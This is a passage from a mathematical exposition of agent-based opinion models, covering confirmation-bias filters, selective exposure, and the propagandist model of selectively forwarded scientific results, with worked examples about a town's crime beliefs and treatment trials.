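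The agent's opinion stops changing before it reaches the station's because she also hears people who agree with her. The station's reports alone would not have this effect, since a distant claim makes her slightly less certain, through the second term, and so more open to the next report. With the published weight, even an agent who starts 0.5 away would come to accept the station's view after a few hundred reports if she heard only the station.

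Martins saw agents freeze in the same way in simulations without a fixed source. After 10 million exchanges among 20,000 agents, the average standard deviation had fallen from 0.1 to 0.000016. In another run, most agents ended near 0.5, but one ended at 0.26. Its distance from the average was more than 32 times the standard deviation of the final opinions. He describes the result as stubbornness rather than extremism, because most agents nearly agree but can no longer influence one another.

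### Hard cut-offs

Bounded-confidence models replace the gradual decline in weight with a cut-off. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, describe a version by Pineda and Buendía with one fixed media source. When an agent encounters the source, she changes her opinion only if it is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the source's:

$$x'=x+\mu(S-x)\quad\text{if } |x-S|<\epsilon$$

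An agent ignores the source if its view is further from hers than the limit, so she never moves even if she is just outside it. With $\mu=0.5$, an agent inside the limit halves her distance from the source at each encounter.

Martins notes that his model becomes this one if a step function replaces $p^*$. A natural place for the step is the distance at which the agent thinks the speaker is as likely to be informed as not. With the values in the table, that distance is 0.21 for the published weight and 0.27 for the exact one. An agent 0.25 away from the source would therefore ignore it forever under the published weight, but join it within a few encounters under the exact one.

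The cut-off is a convenient approximation for a short simulation, but it changes the long-run result. In Martins' model with fixed uncertainty, a distant source always has a little influence, so a source that never stops eventually persuades everyone. A hard cut-off instead assumes that some of the audience can never be persuaded. A simulated town may therefore remain divided only because the modeller chose a small $\epsilon$.

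### Reading reports through one's own belief

The next filter changes the content of a report, rather than the chance that the speaker is informed. In the 2018 model by Sobkowicz, each agent's belief is a probability distribution $X_t(\theta)$ over opinions from −1 to 1. The source is a fixed distribution $S(\theta)$, and an agent who processes a report updates by the rule

$$X_{t+1}(\theta)\propto X_t(\theta)\,S(\theta)\,\bigl[f\,F(\theta)+(1-f)\,U\bigr]$$

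Here $F$ is the filter, $U$ is a uniform distribution and $f$ is the filter's strength. With $f=0$ the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating with $S$ as the likelihood. To model confirmation bias, Sobkowicz sets $F$ equal to the agent's current belief $X_t$, so an agent with $f=1$ treats her existing opinion as new evidence for that opinion whenever she hears a report.

He simulated three groups of 1,000 agents. The "leftists" started with average opinions between −1 and −0.5, the "centrists" between −0.5 and 0.5, and the "rightists" between 0.5 and 1. The labels refer only to positions on the scale. The standard deviations of their beliefs ranged from 0.05 to 0.2, and the source was a normal distribution centred at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. In the filtered runs, agents processed 30 per cent of their encounters with the source and ignored the rest.

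Without a filter, all three groups ended up at 0.6. Agents with broad beliefs changed their opinions early, whereas those with narrow beliefs kept theirs for longer and then switched almost at once. This took fewer than 1,000 steps when agents processed every encounter. Ignoring some encounters only lengthened the process proportionally.

The filter changed the outcome even when it was weak.

| Filter strength $f$ | Result for agents who forget nothing |
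|---|---|
| 1 | Beliefs narrow to a point within ten steps, and the groups stay almost where they began |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | Leftists move part of the way, centrists and rightists show no effect |
| 0.05 | A sizeable gap remains between the rightists and the other two groups |
| About 0.02 or less | The groups come close to consensus at the source's position |

Even a weak filter can have a large effect, because its effect grows as the agent becomes more certain. With a strength of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter gives opinions at the centre of her belief 1.4 times as much weight as distant ones. As reports accumulate, her belief narrows and its peak rises. By the time her standard deviation has fallen to 0.01, the same filter gives the centre more than five times as much weight. Interpreting $f$ as a fixed degree of bias is therefore misleading.

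The update rule in Sobkowicz's model doesn't depend on whether the source is right. Agents multiply their beliefs by the same distribution whether 0.6 is a scientific finding or a lobbyist's false claim. Sobkowicz calls the source's position the true value and presents the divided groups as people who resist the evidence, but the runs describe a false source equally well. With a false source, the unfiltered agents all end up deceived, and the filter protects the leftists. The model can show how far a source moves people, but to show whether filtering makes them more accurate, it would need something that depends on the truth, such as the agents' own experience.

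Sobkowicz's 2017 preprint also proposes a partisan source, which favours positive opinions over negative ones by 6 to 1, with a preference that rises smoothly from the negative end of the scale to the positive end. He did not simulate it, but this moderate preference would drive agents that filter nothing out to the extreme, at +1, because repeatedly multiplying a belief by the same rising curve concentrates it where the curve is highest.

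### Why endless exposure can be worth one report

With a full-strength filter, simple algebra gives the final opinion. Assume that all the distributions are normal and ignore the ends of the scale. The agent's belief after $n$ processed reports has mean $m_n$ and precision $\tau_n$, and the source has mean $S$ and precision $\tau_s$. As in the baseline, precisions add and means are weighted by precision. With $f=1$ the agent multiplies her belief by itself and by the source, so

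$$\tau_{n+1}=2\tau_n+\tau_s,\qquad \tau_{n+1}m_{n+1}=2\tau_nm_n+\tau_sS$$

Solving these equations gives

$$m_n=\frac{2^n(\tau_0m_0+\tau_sS)-\tau_sS}{2^n(\tau_0+\tau_s)-\tau_s}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\tau_0m_0+\tau_sS}{\tau_0+\tau_s}$$

The limit is exactly the estimate that an unfiltered Bayesian would reach after one report.

Each time the agent processes a report, she doubles the weight of everything she believed before, including earlier reports. Relative to her original opinion, the first report counts as half a report, the second as a quarter and the third as an eighth. The total never exceeds one report, however many she hears.

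Take a leftist with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1, listening to Sobkowicz's source. Her precision is 100 and the source's is 6.25, so her final estimate is

$$\frac{100\times(-0.75)+6.25\times0.6}{106.25}\approx-0.67$$

Her opinion reaches −0.71 after one filtered report, −0.69 after two and −0.68 after three. After ten, her standard deviation is 0.003, so she is almost certain of an opinion very close to her original one. An unfiltered agent with the same starting belief would have moved halfway to the source's view after 16 reports.

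The result also holds for non-normal distributions, with a small change. After $n$ reports, the agent's belief is proportional to her original belief raised to the power $2^n$, multiplied by the source's distribution raised to the power $2^n-1$. As $n$ grows, her belief concentrates at the peak of the one-report posterior, which can differ from its mean when the ends of the scale cut off a distribution.

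A fixed-view source therefore gains almost nothing by continuing to report to agents that use a full filter, and its earliest reports matter most. Changing its message after the first few reports would have almost no effect.

### Forgetting and group filters

Sobkowicz also let agents lose some of their certainty. When an agent ignores an encounter, her new belief is a mixture of her current belief, with weight $m$, and a normal distribution with the same mean but her original standard deviation, with weight $1-m$. With $m=1$ she loses no certainty, and with $m=0$ she keeps her opinion but returns to her original level of doubt.

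This can defeat even the full-strength filter. When $m$ was 0.3 or less, the leftists moved to the source's position within a few hundred steps. When it was above about 0.9, they stayed near their starting point. The transition was abrupt, and grew sharper as Sobkowicz extended the runs from 1,000 steps to 50,000.

This happens because the one-report limit depends on the agent's certainty doubling with every report, and forgetting removes that certainty. If the leftist in the example returned to a standard deviation of 0.1 after each filtered report, every report would close 3 per cent of the remaining distance, and the distance would halve about every 23 reports. Forgetting also sped up learning when agents had no filter, even with $m=0.99$. If the source is false, the agents that forget least are therefore the hardest to deceive.

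In another set of runs, the filter $F$ was the average belief of the agent's whole group, which represents people who judge information by whether it fits their side's position. Rightists and centrists behaved much as before. With perfect memory, however, the leftists' final position now changed abruptly instead of gradually with the strength of the filter. They stayed on the left when $f$ was above about 0.43 and ended up in the centre when it was just below that.

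The jump came from feedback within the group. In the first ten steps, the leftists split into a cluster near −0.5 and a partly persuaded cluster near 0.1. Both clusters contribute to the average belief that every agent uses as a filter. With a slightly weaker filter, the persuaded cluster was large enough to pull the average towards itself, which made the source's reports more acceptable to the rest. The cluster was too small to last when the filter was slightly stronger, and its members returned to the left.

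The value 0.43 applies only to this set of agents and settings. When Sobkowicz set $m$ to 0.5, the jump disappeared and the leftists' final position changed smoothly with $f$. He also notes that real groups might expel the persuaded members as traitors and stop counting their opinions. The group would then split within about 25 to 50 steps instead of moving together.

### Misreading contrary reports

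Sobkowicz's agents weaken reports that don't fit their beliefs. In Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999), an agent can mistake a signal for its opposite. She starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of independent signals. Once she favours one hypothesis, she correctly reads every signal that supports it, but with some fixed probability she misreads a contrary signal as support. She doesn't know that she does this, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule exactly.

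Nishi and Masuda (2018), in *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias*, restate the condition under which she can remain wrong forever. Suppose that each signal is right with probability $r$ and that she misreads contrary signals with probability $\lambda$. While she favours the false hypothesis, a share $1-r$ of the signals supports it by chance, and she misreads another $r\lambda$ as support. If these add up to more than half, her belief drifts further from the truth. This happens when

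$$\lambda>1-\frac{1}{2r}$$

If signals are right 60 per cent of the time, the threshold is misreading 17 per cent of the contrary ones. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, the threshold is 44 per cent. Endless evidence corrects an agent who misreads a smaller share than this, but one who misreads a larger share may become almost certain of either hypothesis, depending largely on the early signals.

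The same calculation applies to the town's station, which reports a rise in crime on nine mornings out of ten whatever the facts. Consider a sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.1 that crime is rising, assumes each bulletin has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and misreads half of the reports of a rise. She thinks she hears a rise on only 45 per cent of mornings, so her belief in a rise tends to fall. She has about a 30 per cent chance of a long enough run of correctly read reports to change her mind. Otherwise she becomes certain that crime is not rising, despite the station's reports. Without misreading, the station would almost certainly have persuaded her that it was.

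Rabin and Schrag show that misreading usually makes people overconfident, because someone who holds a strong belief has probably misread some evidence against it. If the evidence she has perceived is nearly balanced, an observer who knew about her bias might conclude that the opposite hypothesis was more likely. However, someone who has recently changed her mind tends to be underconfident, because until then she was misreading the evidence for her new opinion.

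Ignoring a report has exactly half the effect of misreading it, because ignoring it leaves the sceptic's log-odds unchanged, while misreading it moves them a full step in the wrong direction instead of the right one. To keep her belief drifting away from the station's, she must misread more than 44 per cent of its reports of a rise. If she only ignored reports, she would have to ignore more than 89 per cent of them.

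Rabin and Schrag also distinguish misreading from losing interest. If thinking about news takes effort, a Bayesian who is already fairly sure may sensibly stop paying attention. They cite an experiment by Bruner and Potter in which people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a very blurred image identified it, compared with over half of those who began with a slightly blurred one. Those who began with the very blurred image may have settled on a guess and stopped looking. A model should hold people's beliefs fixed once they stop looking, but let those beliefs grow stronger if they misread what they see.

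### Choosing what to hear

Selective exposure acts before any of these filters, because an agent can't discount or misread a bulletin she never hears. The simplest way to model it is to assume that people prefer outlets they agree with. Zheng and Porter do this in their own model, which has two media sources with opinions $M$ and $-M$. They keep the hard cut-off for conversations between people but drop it for the media, since mass media reach people of all opinions. When an agent with opinion $x$ encounters the media, she hears the positive source with probability

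$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

and the negative one otherwise. With their choice of $\beta=5$, an agent at 0.5 hears the positive source 92 per cent of the time. She moves halfway towards whichever source she hears.

If $M$ is 0.4 or less, a large cluster of agents stays in the middle. If $M$ is greater, a small chance lean to one side makes the agents hear more from that side, and the whole cluster drifts towards one source. For $M=0.5$, the paper's equation for the resting point puts the cluster at about 0.36. The threshold follows from the assumed preference rather than from a fact about media. For an agent near zero, the average pull of the media is proportional to $\beta M/2-1$, so the cluster starts to drift when $M$ exceeds $2/\beta$. If agents were half as selective, the threshold would be 0.8.

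Other models derive the preference instead of assuming it. Calvert (1985) showed in *The value of biased information* that someone who cares only about making a good decision should sometimes choose a biased adviser who shares her views, even if that advice is no cheaper or more pleasant to hear. This is because information is useful only if it might change a decision.

Suppose a householder must decide whether to buy a burglar alarm, which is worth having only if crime is rising. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is. She can listen to one of two stations, and she knows how accurate each is. The alarmist station always reports a rise when there is one, but when there isn't, it reports no rise only 85 per cent of the time. The reassuring station always reports no rise when there is none, but when crime is rising, it reports a rise only 85 per cent of the time.

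If the reassuring station reports no rise, her belief falls only to 57 per cent and she still buys the alarm. The station can't change her decision, so it is useless to her. If the alarmist station reports no rise, she knows that there isn't one and saves her money. Listening to it raises her chance of deciding correctly from 90 to 98.5 per cent. Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, makes the same point about advisers. Someone with a strong opinion needs strong evidence to change it, and an adviser who readily recommends the alternative can't provide any. A like-minded adviser can, but will usually agree and so reinforce the opinion. Suen finds that the resulting bias can become permanent if information is costly.

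*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a policy opposes it, a leader learns something about its dangers that a neutral adviser couldn't have conveyed.

Unlike the filters above, this kind of selection doesn't require agents to make a mistake. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) argues that an outside observer could easily take it for confirmation bias, as when a party's committed supporters ignore its opponents' debates because they have already decided how to vote. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) instead justifies it by arguing that people seek to reduce their uncertainty and an opposing source would increase it. This is less convincing for an ordinary Bayesian, because no source increases her uncertainty on average, although a single contrary report can.

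The best choice may also change if she can listen more than once. Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, study people who can stop listening at any time but lose some payoff for each period they listen. In their two-period example, a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one −1, and each report reduces the payoff by 0.125. The stations are as accurate as those in the alarm example.

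| Her probability that crime is rising | What she does first |
|---|---|
| Below 7% or above 93% | Decides without listening |
| 7–27% or 73–93% | Hears the station that leans her way |
| 27–73% | Hears the station that leans the other way |

People with strong views behave as Calvert and Suen would predict, but moderates do the opposite. The reassuring station never falsely reports a rise, so its report of one would be conclusive, and a householder who is 70 per cent sure of a rise thinks she will probably hear that report. If she doesn't, she can listen again. The expected value of this plan is 0.793, only slightly more than the 0.785 from hearing the alarmist station once. In their full model, where people can listen for as long as they like, moderates choose the opposing side only if the cost of information is low enough. At a higher cost, everyone who listens chooses their own side,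 and if the cost is too high, nobody listens.

Che and Mierendorff then model a whole population with these habits. People who start with their own side's outlet become more polarised. Some discover the truth, and the rest become sure enough to stop listening, some of them wrongly. Everyone who starts with the opposing outlet eventually learns the truth.

Even an outlet that shares their leanings doesn't mislead these listeners on average, though, because they know how it behaves. Suppose crime is not rising, and many householders who think there is a 70 per cent chance that it is each hear a separate report from the alarmist station. The reports lower that belief to zero for 85 per cent of them and raise it to 94 per cent for the others. Their average belief falls from 70 to 14 per cent.

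The results would be very different if a fixed-view source imitated the alarmist station. It would always report a rise, but listeners would still expect it to report no rise on 85 per cent of the occasions when there was none. All of those householders would reach 94 per cent after one report and then stop listening, since more information would no longer seem worth obtaining.

Moderates on the other side would fare no better. A householder with a belief of 30 per cent would choose the alarmist station first, because it is biased against her view. One report would raise her belief to 74 per cent, and a second would raise it to 95 per cent.

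## When the source reports only true but selected findings

A source can also filter the evidence that reaches its audience. In 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to fight research linking smoking to cancer with research of their own. The following year, their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable findings. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this the tobacco strategy.

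*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models selective reporting when everybody updates by Bayes' rule. Nobody falsifies a result, but policymakers can still become nearly certain of something false while the scientists they rely on learn the truth.

### The propagandist model

Scientists choose between two treatments. They all know that the old one, A, works half the time. The new one, B, works either slightly more or slightly less than half the time, by the same margin in either case. B is in fact better. Each scientist starts by assigning a random probability to B being better, and each round of the simulation then has four steps.

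1. Scientists who think B is probably better test it on a fixed number of patients. The others use A and learn nothing new about B.
2. Scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs.
3. Each policymaker hears the results of some of the scientists.
4. A propagandist, who sees every result, forwards to all the policymakers only those that favour A. The policymakers update on everything they have received.

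The policymakers start out sceptical, each assigning B a probability between 0 and 0.5 of being better. They run no studies and influence nobody, and the propagandist never influences the scientists. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99 per cent sure that B is better or when all of them have given up on it. Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists gave up, at most a tenth of the total.

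The number of scientists ranged from 4 to 50, the patients per study from 1 to 1,000, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.7. Policymakers heard from as few as one scientist or as many as all of them. The scientists formed either a cycle, in which each talks to two neighbours, or a complete network, in which everyone talks to everyone.

### The 24 per cent threshold

Suppose B works 60 per cent of the time, the rival hypothesis is that it works 40 per cent of the time, and each study has ten patients. A study with $s$ successes changes the log-odds that B is better by

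$$(2s-10)\ln 1.5$$

The average study has six successes, so it adds 0.81. By chance, about 17 per cent of studies have four successes or fewer and so favour A. The propagandist forwards only these, and each subtracts 1.15 on average. The forwarding subtracts 0.19 per study when averaged over all the studies that the scientists produce.

If a health official hears a share $f$ of the scientists directly, the drift in her log-odds, calculated as for the baseline agents, is

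$$0.81f-0.19$$

per study produced. This is zero when $f$ is 0.235. An official who hears less than about 24 per cent of the scientists therefore drifts towards the false view, even though every result she receives is real.

When all twenty scientists test B, an official who hears from five of them gains 0.24 per round on average, while one who hears from four loses 0.57. This close to the threshold, luck still affects the outcome after many rounds. If the official who hears from four starts with a probability of 0.25 that B is better, she still has more than a one in four chance of favouring B after ten rounds.

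Weatherall and colleagues approximate the same opposing influences by multiplying the official's probability by one factor for the scientists and another for the propagandist. In this approximation, whose influence is stronger can depend on the official's current belief, but on the log-odds scale it does not.

The threshold depends on several assumptions. The official considers only two success rates for B, and she treats the forwarded studies as if they were a random sample. She also counts some studies twice, because the propagandist may forward a result she has already heard from the scientist who produced it. Weatherall and colleagues defend the double counting as representing the effect of repetition. When they removed it, the results were similar but the propagandist was less effective, especially against policymakers who heard many scientists. In the example, removing it lowers the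 threshold from 24 to 19 per cent, so the official who hears four of the twenty would drift towards the truth.

### What makes selective sharing effective

The same calculation gives the threshold for other kinds of study.

| B's true success rate | Patients per study | Share of scientists she must hear directly | The same, if she drops duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | Even 100% is too few | 67% |
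| 0.6 | 5 | 51% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 24% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 10 | 79% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3% | 3% |

Small studies and small differences between treatments produce more misleading results for the propagandist to forward. In the simulations, policymakers did better when they heard from more scientists, when B's advantage was larger and when studies had more patients. With a fixed total of 100 patients per round, they did better if two scientists studied 50 each than if ten studied 10 each.

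Adding scientists can make the official's beliefs less accurate. If she has time to follow only five scientists, she drifts towards the truth in a community of twenty. In a community of fifty she still follows only five, but the propagandist has two and a half times as many studies to choose from, and she drifts away from the truth, losing about 5.5 per round.

The outcome also depends on how quickly the scientists agree, because the run stops when they do. In a complete network, twenty scientists testing B gain about 16 units of log-odds in one round, and most runs would end before the official who hears four of them had changed opinion much. Scientists in a cycle take longer to agree, which gives the propagandist more time.

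O'Connor and Weatherall, in *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, explain why sparse networks can be good for scientists. When everyone sees every result, a few misleading studies can make the whole community abandon the better treatment, whereas a sparse network preserves pockets of accurate belief. Debate is also slower in a sparse network, which can harm policymakers, but only if the propagandist is winning. When B's success rate was 0.7 and studies had twenty patients, the slower debate gave policymakers more time to learn the truth.

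A modeller should therefore report the direction of the drift as well as the average belief at the end of a run. An average of 0.2 might describe policymakers who will never accept B, or ones who would have become certain that B is worse if the run had continued. In both cases, belief in B has drifted down from a starting average of 0.25, but the final average depends mostly on how long the drift has lasted.

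### Funding studies and publishing only some of them

In the second version of the model, the propagandist runs its own studies of B instead of forwarding other people's results. It uses the same methods as the scientists but publishes only the studies that favour A. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production.

Having more scientists now always helps the policymakers, because the propagandist no longer draws on their results. A larger propaganda budget hurts the policymakers. For a given budget, the propagandist does best by dividing its patients into the smallest possible studies.

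Using the earlier figures, suppose the official hears from all ten scientists, who together add 8.1 to her log-odds each round, and the propagandist has funds for 50 patients.

| How the propagandist divides 50 patients | Average effect on her log-odds per round |
|---|---|
| One study of 50 | −0.10 |
| Five studies of 10 | −0.95 |
| Fifty studies of 1 | −8.1 |

A propagandist with fifty one-patient studies publishes about twenty failures and hides about thirty successes. The published failures exactly cancel the average effect of the scientists' 100 patients. A real audience would probably notice a stream of one-patient studies that all failed, but the model's policymakers can't become suspicious.

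Selective sharing is often the better choice for the propagandist because it costs almost nothing. To match the effect of forwarding results from twenty scientists, the propagandist would have to run twenty ten-patient studies of its own every round, or about 24 one-patient studies, though a real audience would be more likely to question studies that small. Weatherall and colleagues add that audiences may dismiss industry studies because of who paid for them, whereas the results a selective sharer forwards come from independent scientists.

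### Journalists who report both sides

The selection need not be intentional. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who follows such a rule and is the policymakers' only source. Each round, the journalist randomly picks one result that favours B and one that favours A. If one side has no new result, the journalist repeats that side's last one.

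They compared even-handed reporting with reporting two randomly chosen results and with reporting every result, in complete networks of 6, 10 and 20 scientists. Even-handed reporting never made the policymakers' beliefs more accurate than the alternatives did, and often made them much less accurate. The beliefs still moved towards the truth, but more slowly.

In the worked example, a result that favours B adds 1.58 on average and one that favours A subtracts 1.15, so a balanced pair adds 0.44. Two random results would add 1.62, and all twenty would add 16.2. A balanced pair adds a little because results favouring the better treatment tend to be more lopsided. If each study had only one patient, a success and a failure would cancel exactly, and the audience would learn nothing from any number of balanced pairs.

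### How to correct for selection

An official who knows the propagandist's rule can do much better. She should first ignore any forwarded study she has already heard about, since it gives her no new evidence. For the scientists she doesn't hear from directly, she should work out how probable the propagandist's behaviour is under each hypothesis.

If B is better, a ten-patient study has a 17 per cent chance of favouring A, and if B is worse, a 63 per cent chance. When a scientist has completed a study and the propagandist doesn't forward it, the official can infer that it didn't favour A. The probability of this silence is 0.83 if B is better and 0.37 if it is worse, so it adds

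$$\ln\frac{0.834}{0.367}\approx0.82$$

to her log-odds. The forwarded studies still count against B at face value. Averaged over both cases, each study by a scientist she doesn't hear now adds 0.49. The official who hears four of twenty scientists gains about 11 units per round instead of losing 0.57, which is two thirds of what she would gain from hearing all twenty.

She can treat silence as evidence only if she knows how many studies the scientists have completed. Suppose she has received ten studies that favour A and doesn't know how many others exist. It would typically take about 16 studies to produce those ten if B is worse, and about 60 if B is better. Unless she knows which total is more plausible, she can't learn anything about B from the number she received.

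She can still learn from the contents of the forwarded studies by conditioning on the fact that each one passed the filter:

$$P(s\mid\text{forwarded},H)=\frac{P(s\mid H)}{P(\text{forwarded}\mid H)}$$

This adds $\ln(0.633/0.166)$, or 1.34, to the log-odds from each forwarded study. A study with four successes out of ten now changes her log-odds by +0.53 instead of −0.81. It counts as evidence for B because, if B were truly bad, a forwarded study would usually have fewer successes. A study with three successes still counts slightly against B. On average, each forwarded study adds 0.19, but only one study in six is forwarded, so she learns about fifteen times more slowly than if she knew the total number of studies.

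Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, apply the same reasoning to journals that publish only statistically significant results. A reader who takes the published results at face value converges on an effect size that is too far from zero, while a reader who uses the likelihood conditional on publication converges on the true one. She does not need to know the exact publication rule in advance. If her prior allows for various distortions, she can learn how severe they are from the pattern of published results.

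### When the correction goes wrong

A reader who is confident of the wrong selection rule can still be misled after correcting for selection. Suppose the propagandist forwards only studies with three successes or fewer, while the official thinks the limit is four and doesn't know how many studies exist. Each forwarded study lowers her log-odds for the true view by 1.83 on average. To correct for selection she should add back 1.94, but she adds only 1.34. Her log-odds therefore fall by an average of 0.49 per forwarded study, and she drifts towards the false view.

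The official can also make the opposite mistake. If B is worse, and she knows how many studies exist but wrongly assumes that the propagandist forwards every result favouring A, she will take each missing study as one that didn't favour A. She then becomes convinced that B is better if the propagandist actually forwards a random selection of fewer than about 54 per cent of the results favouring A. Missing reports are useful evidence only if she knows how the propagandist chooses what to forward.

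Heesen and Bright doubt that the people who carry research to the public can make such corrections. They call these people go-betweens, a group that includes journalists, civil servants and consultants. Few go-betweens know which studies journals reject or how many scientists never submit. Heesen and Bright therefore favour policies such as preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their plans before starting a study. The official in the example could get the total she needs from a complete register.

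They also concede that reading every study takes time. If the question is only whether an effect is positive or negative, and journals publish only extreme results, a reader may prefer the biased literature. In their simulations of a more ordinary problem, estimating the size of an effect, publishing everything was better when reading took little time, and naive readers gained the most from it. When reading took longer, some of the simulated readers were better off with only the published result.

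### Biased researchers and industrial selection

The propagandist in these models does not interfere with the scientists. An earlier paper, Holman and Bruner's *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), puts a biased researcher inside the scientific network. This researcher runs experiments whose results come from a distribution that favours the worse treatment, and shares those results with the other scientists. The community then never converges on the truth unless its members can protect themselves, for instance by choosing whom to trust.

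Larger studies make it easier for agents to identify and ignore a biased researcher's results, because those results become more improbable given what the agents believe. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model is harder to detect from any single result, since each one comes from the same distribution as everyone else's.

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show that a company can bias a field even when no researcher is biased and no result is hidden. Their example is a class of drugs that doctors prescribed to prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether patients' heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks to measure. Others judged them by whether patients lived longer, which took years. Companies funded the first group, who published prolifically and gained influence. A large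 trial eventually found that the drugs increased deaths, and one estimate puts the number of deaths in the tens or even hundreds of thousands.

In the simulation, twenty researchers compare a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Their methods differ slightly, so the apparent success rates vary. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods make the drug look at least 3 percentage points better than it is. When a researcher leaves, the replacement copies the method of an existing member, most likely a productive one. The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better option. When all the researchers used the same method, the company could not select among them, and its spending had no such effect.

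Independent funding could make the problem worse. A public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers gave more money to those whom industry had already made productive. The outcome improved when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

To correct for this, an official would need to know how each method distorts the result and how the company's money changed the mix of methods. Asking which results the company withheld wouldn't help, because it withheld none.

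### An evidence-resistant minority

Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, model people who misinterpret evidence instead of selecting it. Their 1,000 agents start with a 1 per cent belief that the climate is warming. Each year, every agent fits a trend $\beta$ to recent global temperatures and multiplies her odds by

$$10^{\beta-S}$$

where $S$ is her bias against seeing warming. Mainstream scientists have an $S$ of zero and typically use the last 15 years of data. Contrarians have an $S$ of 0.015 and use the last three.

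Unbiased agents who looked at only three years of data at a time still came to accept warming, because they updated on every three-year window, including the warm ones. A propagandist who forwarded only the cooling periods would have had a much stronger effect than the short window did.

Lewandowsky and colleagues then made contrarians 3, 10 or 20 per cent of the community and varied their share of the communication separately. The scientists always eventually agreed, but contrarians delayed agreement except when they made up 3 per cent of both the community and the communication. The public, which heard only other people's interpretations, also came to accept warming if contrarians spoke in proportion to their numbers, even at 20 per cent. It remained unconvinced only when contrarians were over-represented, as they would be under even-handed reporting.

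The timing of these results is less reliable than their direction. Successive 15-year trends share most of their data, and agents also hear about trends from colleagues five times a year, often the same trend they have just calculated. The agents treat each message as new evidence, so they count the same temperatures many times. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated public accepted climate change far later than the American public did.

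### Limited evidence and distracting causes

Scientists in Weatherall and colleagues' model can produce new studies forever, so the propagandist never runs out of misleading ones. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, instead gives 30 agents a fixed set of nine facts to discover and discuss. The agents know how the facts bear on the hypothesis, and hearing a fact again does not change their beliefs. When a quarter of the agents shared only misleading facts, the group's average error roughly doubled during much of the simulation, but the others would eventually find the remaining facts and recover. Selection can therefore cause a permanent error in the first model and a temporary one in the second, largely because the models differ in how they handle new and repeated evidence.

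A company can also mislead by funding good research on a different question. In *Industrial Distraction*, Freeborn and O'Connor (2024) use causal models to show how accurate findings can mislead rational learners by changing their beliefs about what causes what. According to Northeastern University, their examples include tobacco companies that promoted research on asbestos, air pollution and early marriage as causes of lung disease. Someone who learns that asbestos causes lung disease may reasonably blame smoking for fewer of the cases she sees. A model of this effect needs agents with beliefs about several causes at once, because research can be entirely representative of its own subject and still change their opinions about another.

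## Adding conversation between agents

The scientists in the propagandist model talk to one another, but the town's listeners have so far formed their opinions about crime without talking to anyone. Real listeners talk to their neighbours, some of whom never turn on the radio. Listeners can pass the station's claims on to these neighbours and hear about the neighbours' own experience.

### A town that averages its opinions

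Suppose the townspeople are again estimating how much crime has changed. The true change is $T$ and the station always reports $S$. A fraction $\phi$ of the town listens. Each day, every agent moves a share $\kappa$ of the way from her own estimate $x_i$ towards the town's average $m$, and a share $\eta$ of the way towards $T$, because of what she sees for herself. Listeners also move a share $\lambda$ of the way towards $S$:

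$$x_i'=x_i+\kappa(m-x_i)+\eta(T-x_i)+\lambda a_i(S-x_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 for listeners and 0 for everyone else. Talk has no direct effect on the average, because the moves towards it from above and below cancel. If people talk enough to keep the listeners' estimates close to everyone else's, the average changes each day by

$$\phi\lambda(S-m)+\eta(T-m)$$

It stops changing when this is zero, which gives the long-run mean

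$$m=\frac{\phi\lambda S+\eta T}{\phi\lambda+\eta}$$

This has the same form as the precision-share formula from the baseline, except that the size of the audience now multiplies the station's weight.

Suppose that crime is flat, the station reports a rise of 3 per cent, and a fifth of the town listens. With $\lambda=0.05$ and $\eta=0.01$, both $\phi\lambda$ and $\eta$ are 0.01, so the town comes to believe that crime is rising by 1.5 per cent. The table shows the results with less conversation.

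| Daily move towards the town's average ($\kappa$) | Listeners | Everyone else | Town average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.59% | 1.36% | 1.41% |
| Enough to keep everyone together | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Conversation makes the station's listeners more accurate and everyone else less accurate, and it triples the town's average error. A listener who talks to nobody settles close to the station's figure, so each new bulletin barely changes her estimate. If her neighbours keep pulling her away from that figure, each bulletin changes her estimate more, and she passes some of that change on to them.

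If the agents have no evidence of their own, $\eta$ is zero and the formula gives $m=S$, however small the audience. The town's average can take a long time to reach the station's figure, though. With a fifth of the town listening, the distance between them halves about every 69 days, but if only one person in a hundred listens, it halves about every four years. Even a little evidence greatly reduces the influence of a source with few listeners. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and one person in a hundred listens, the town's average settles at 0.14 per cent.

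### Counting the same bulletin many times

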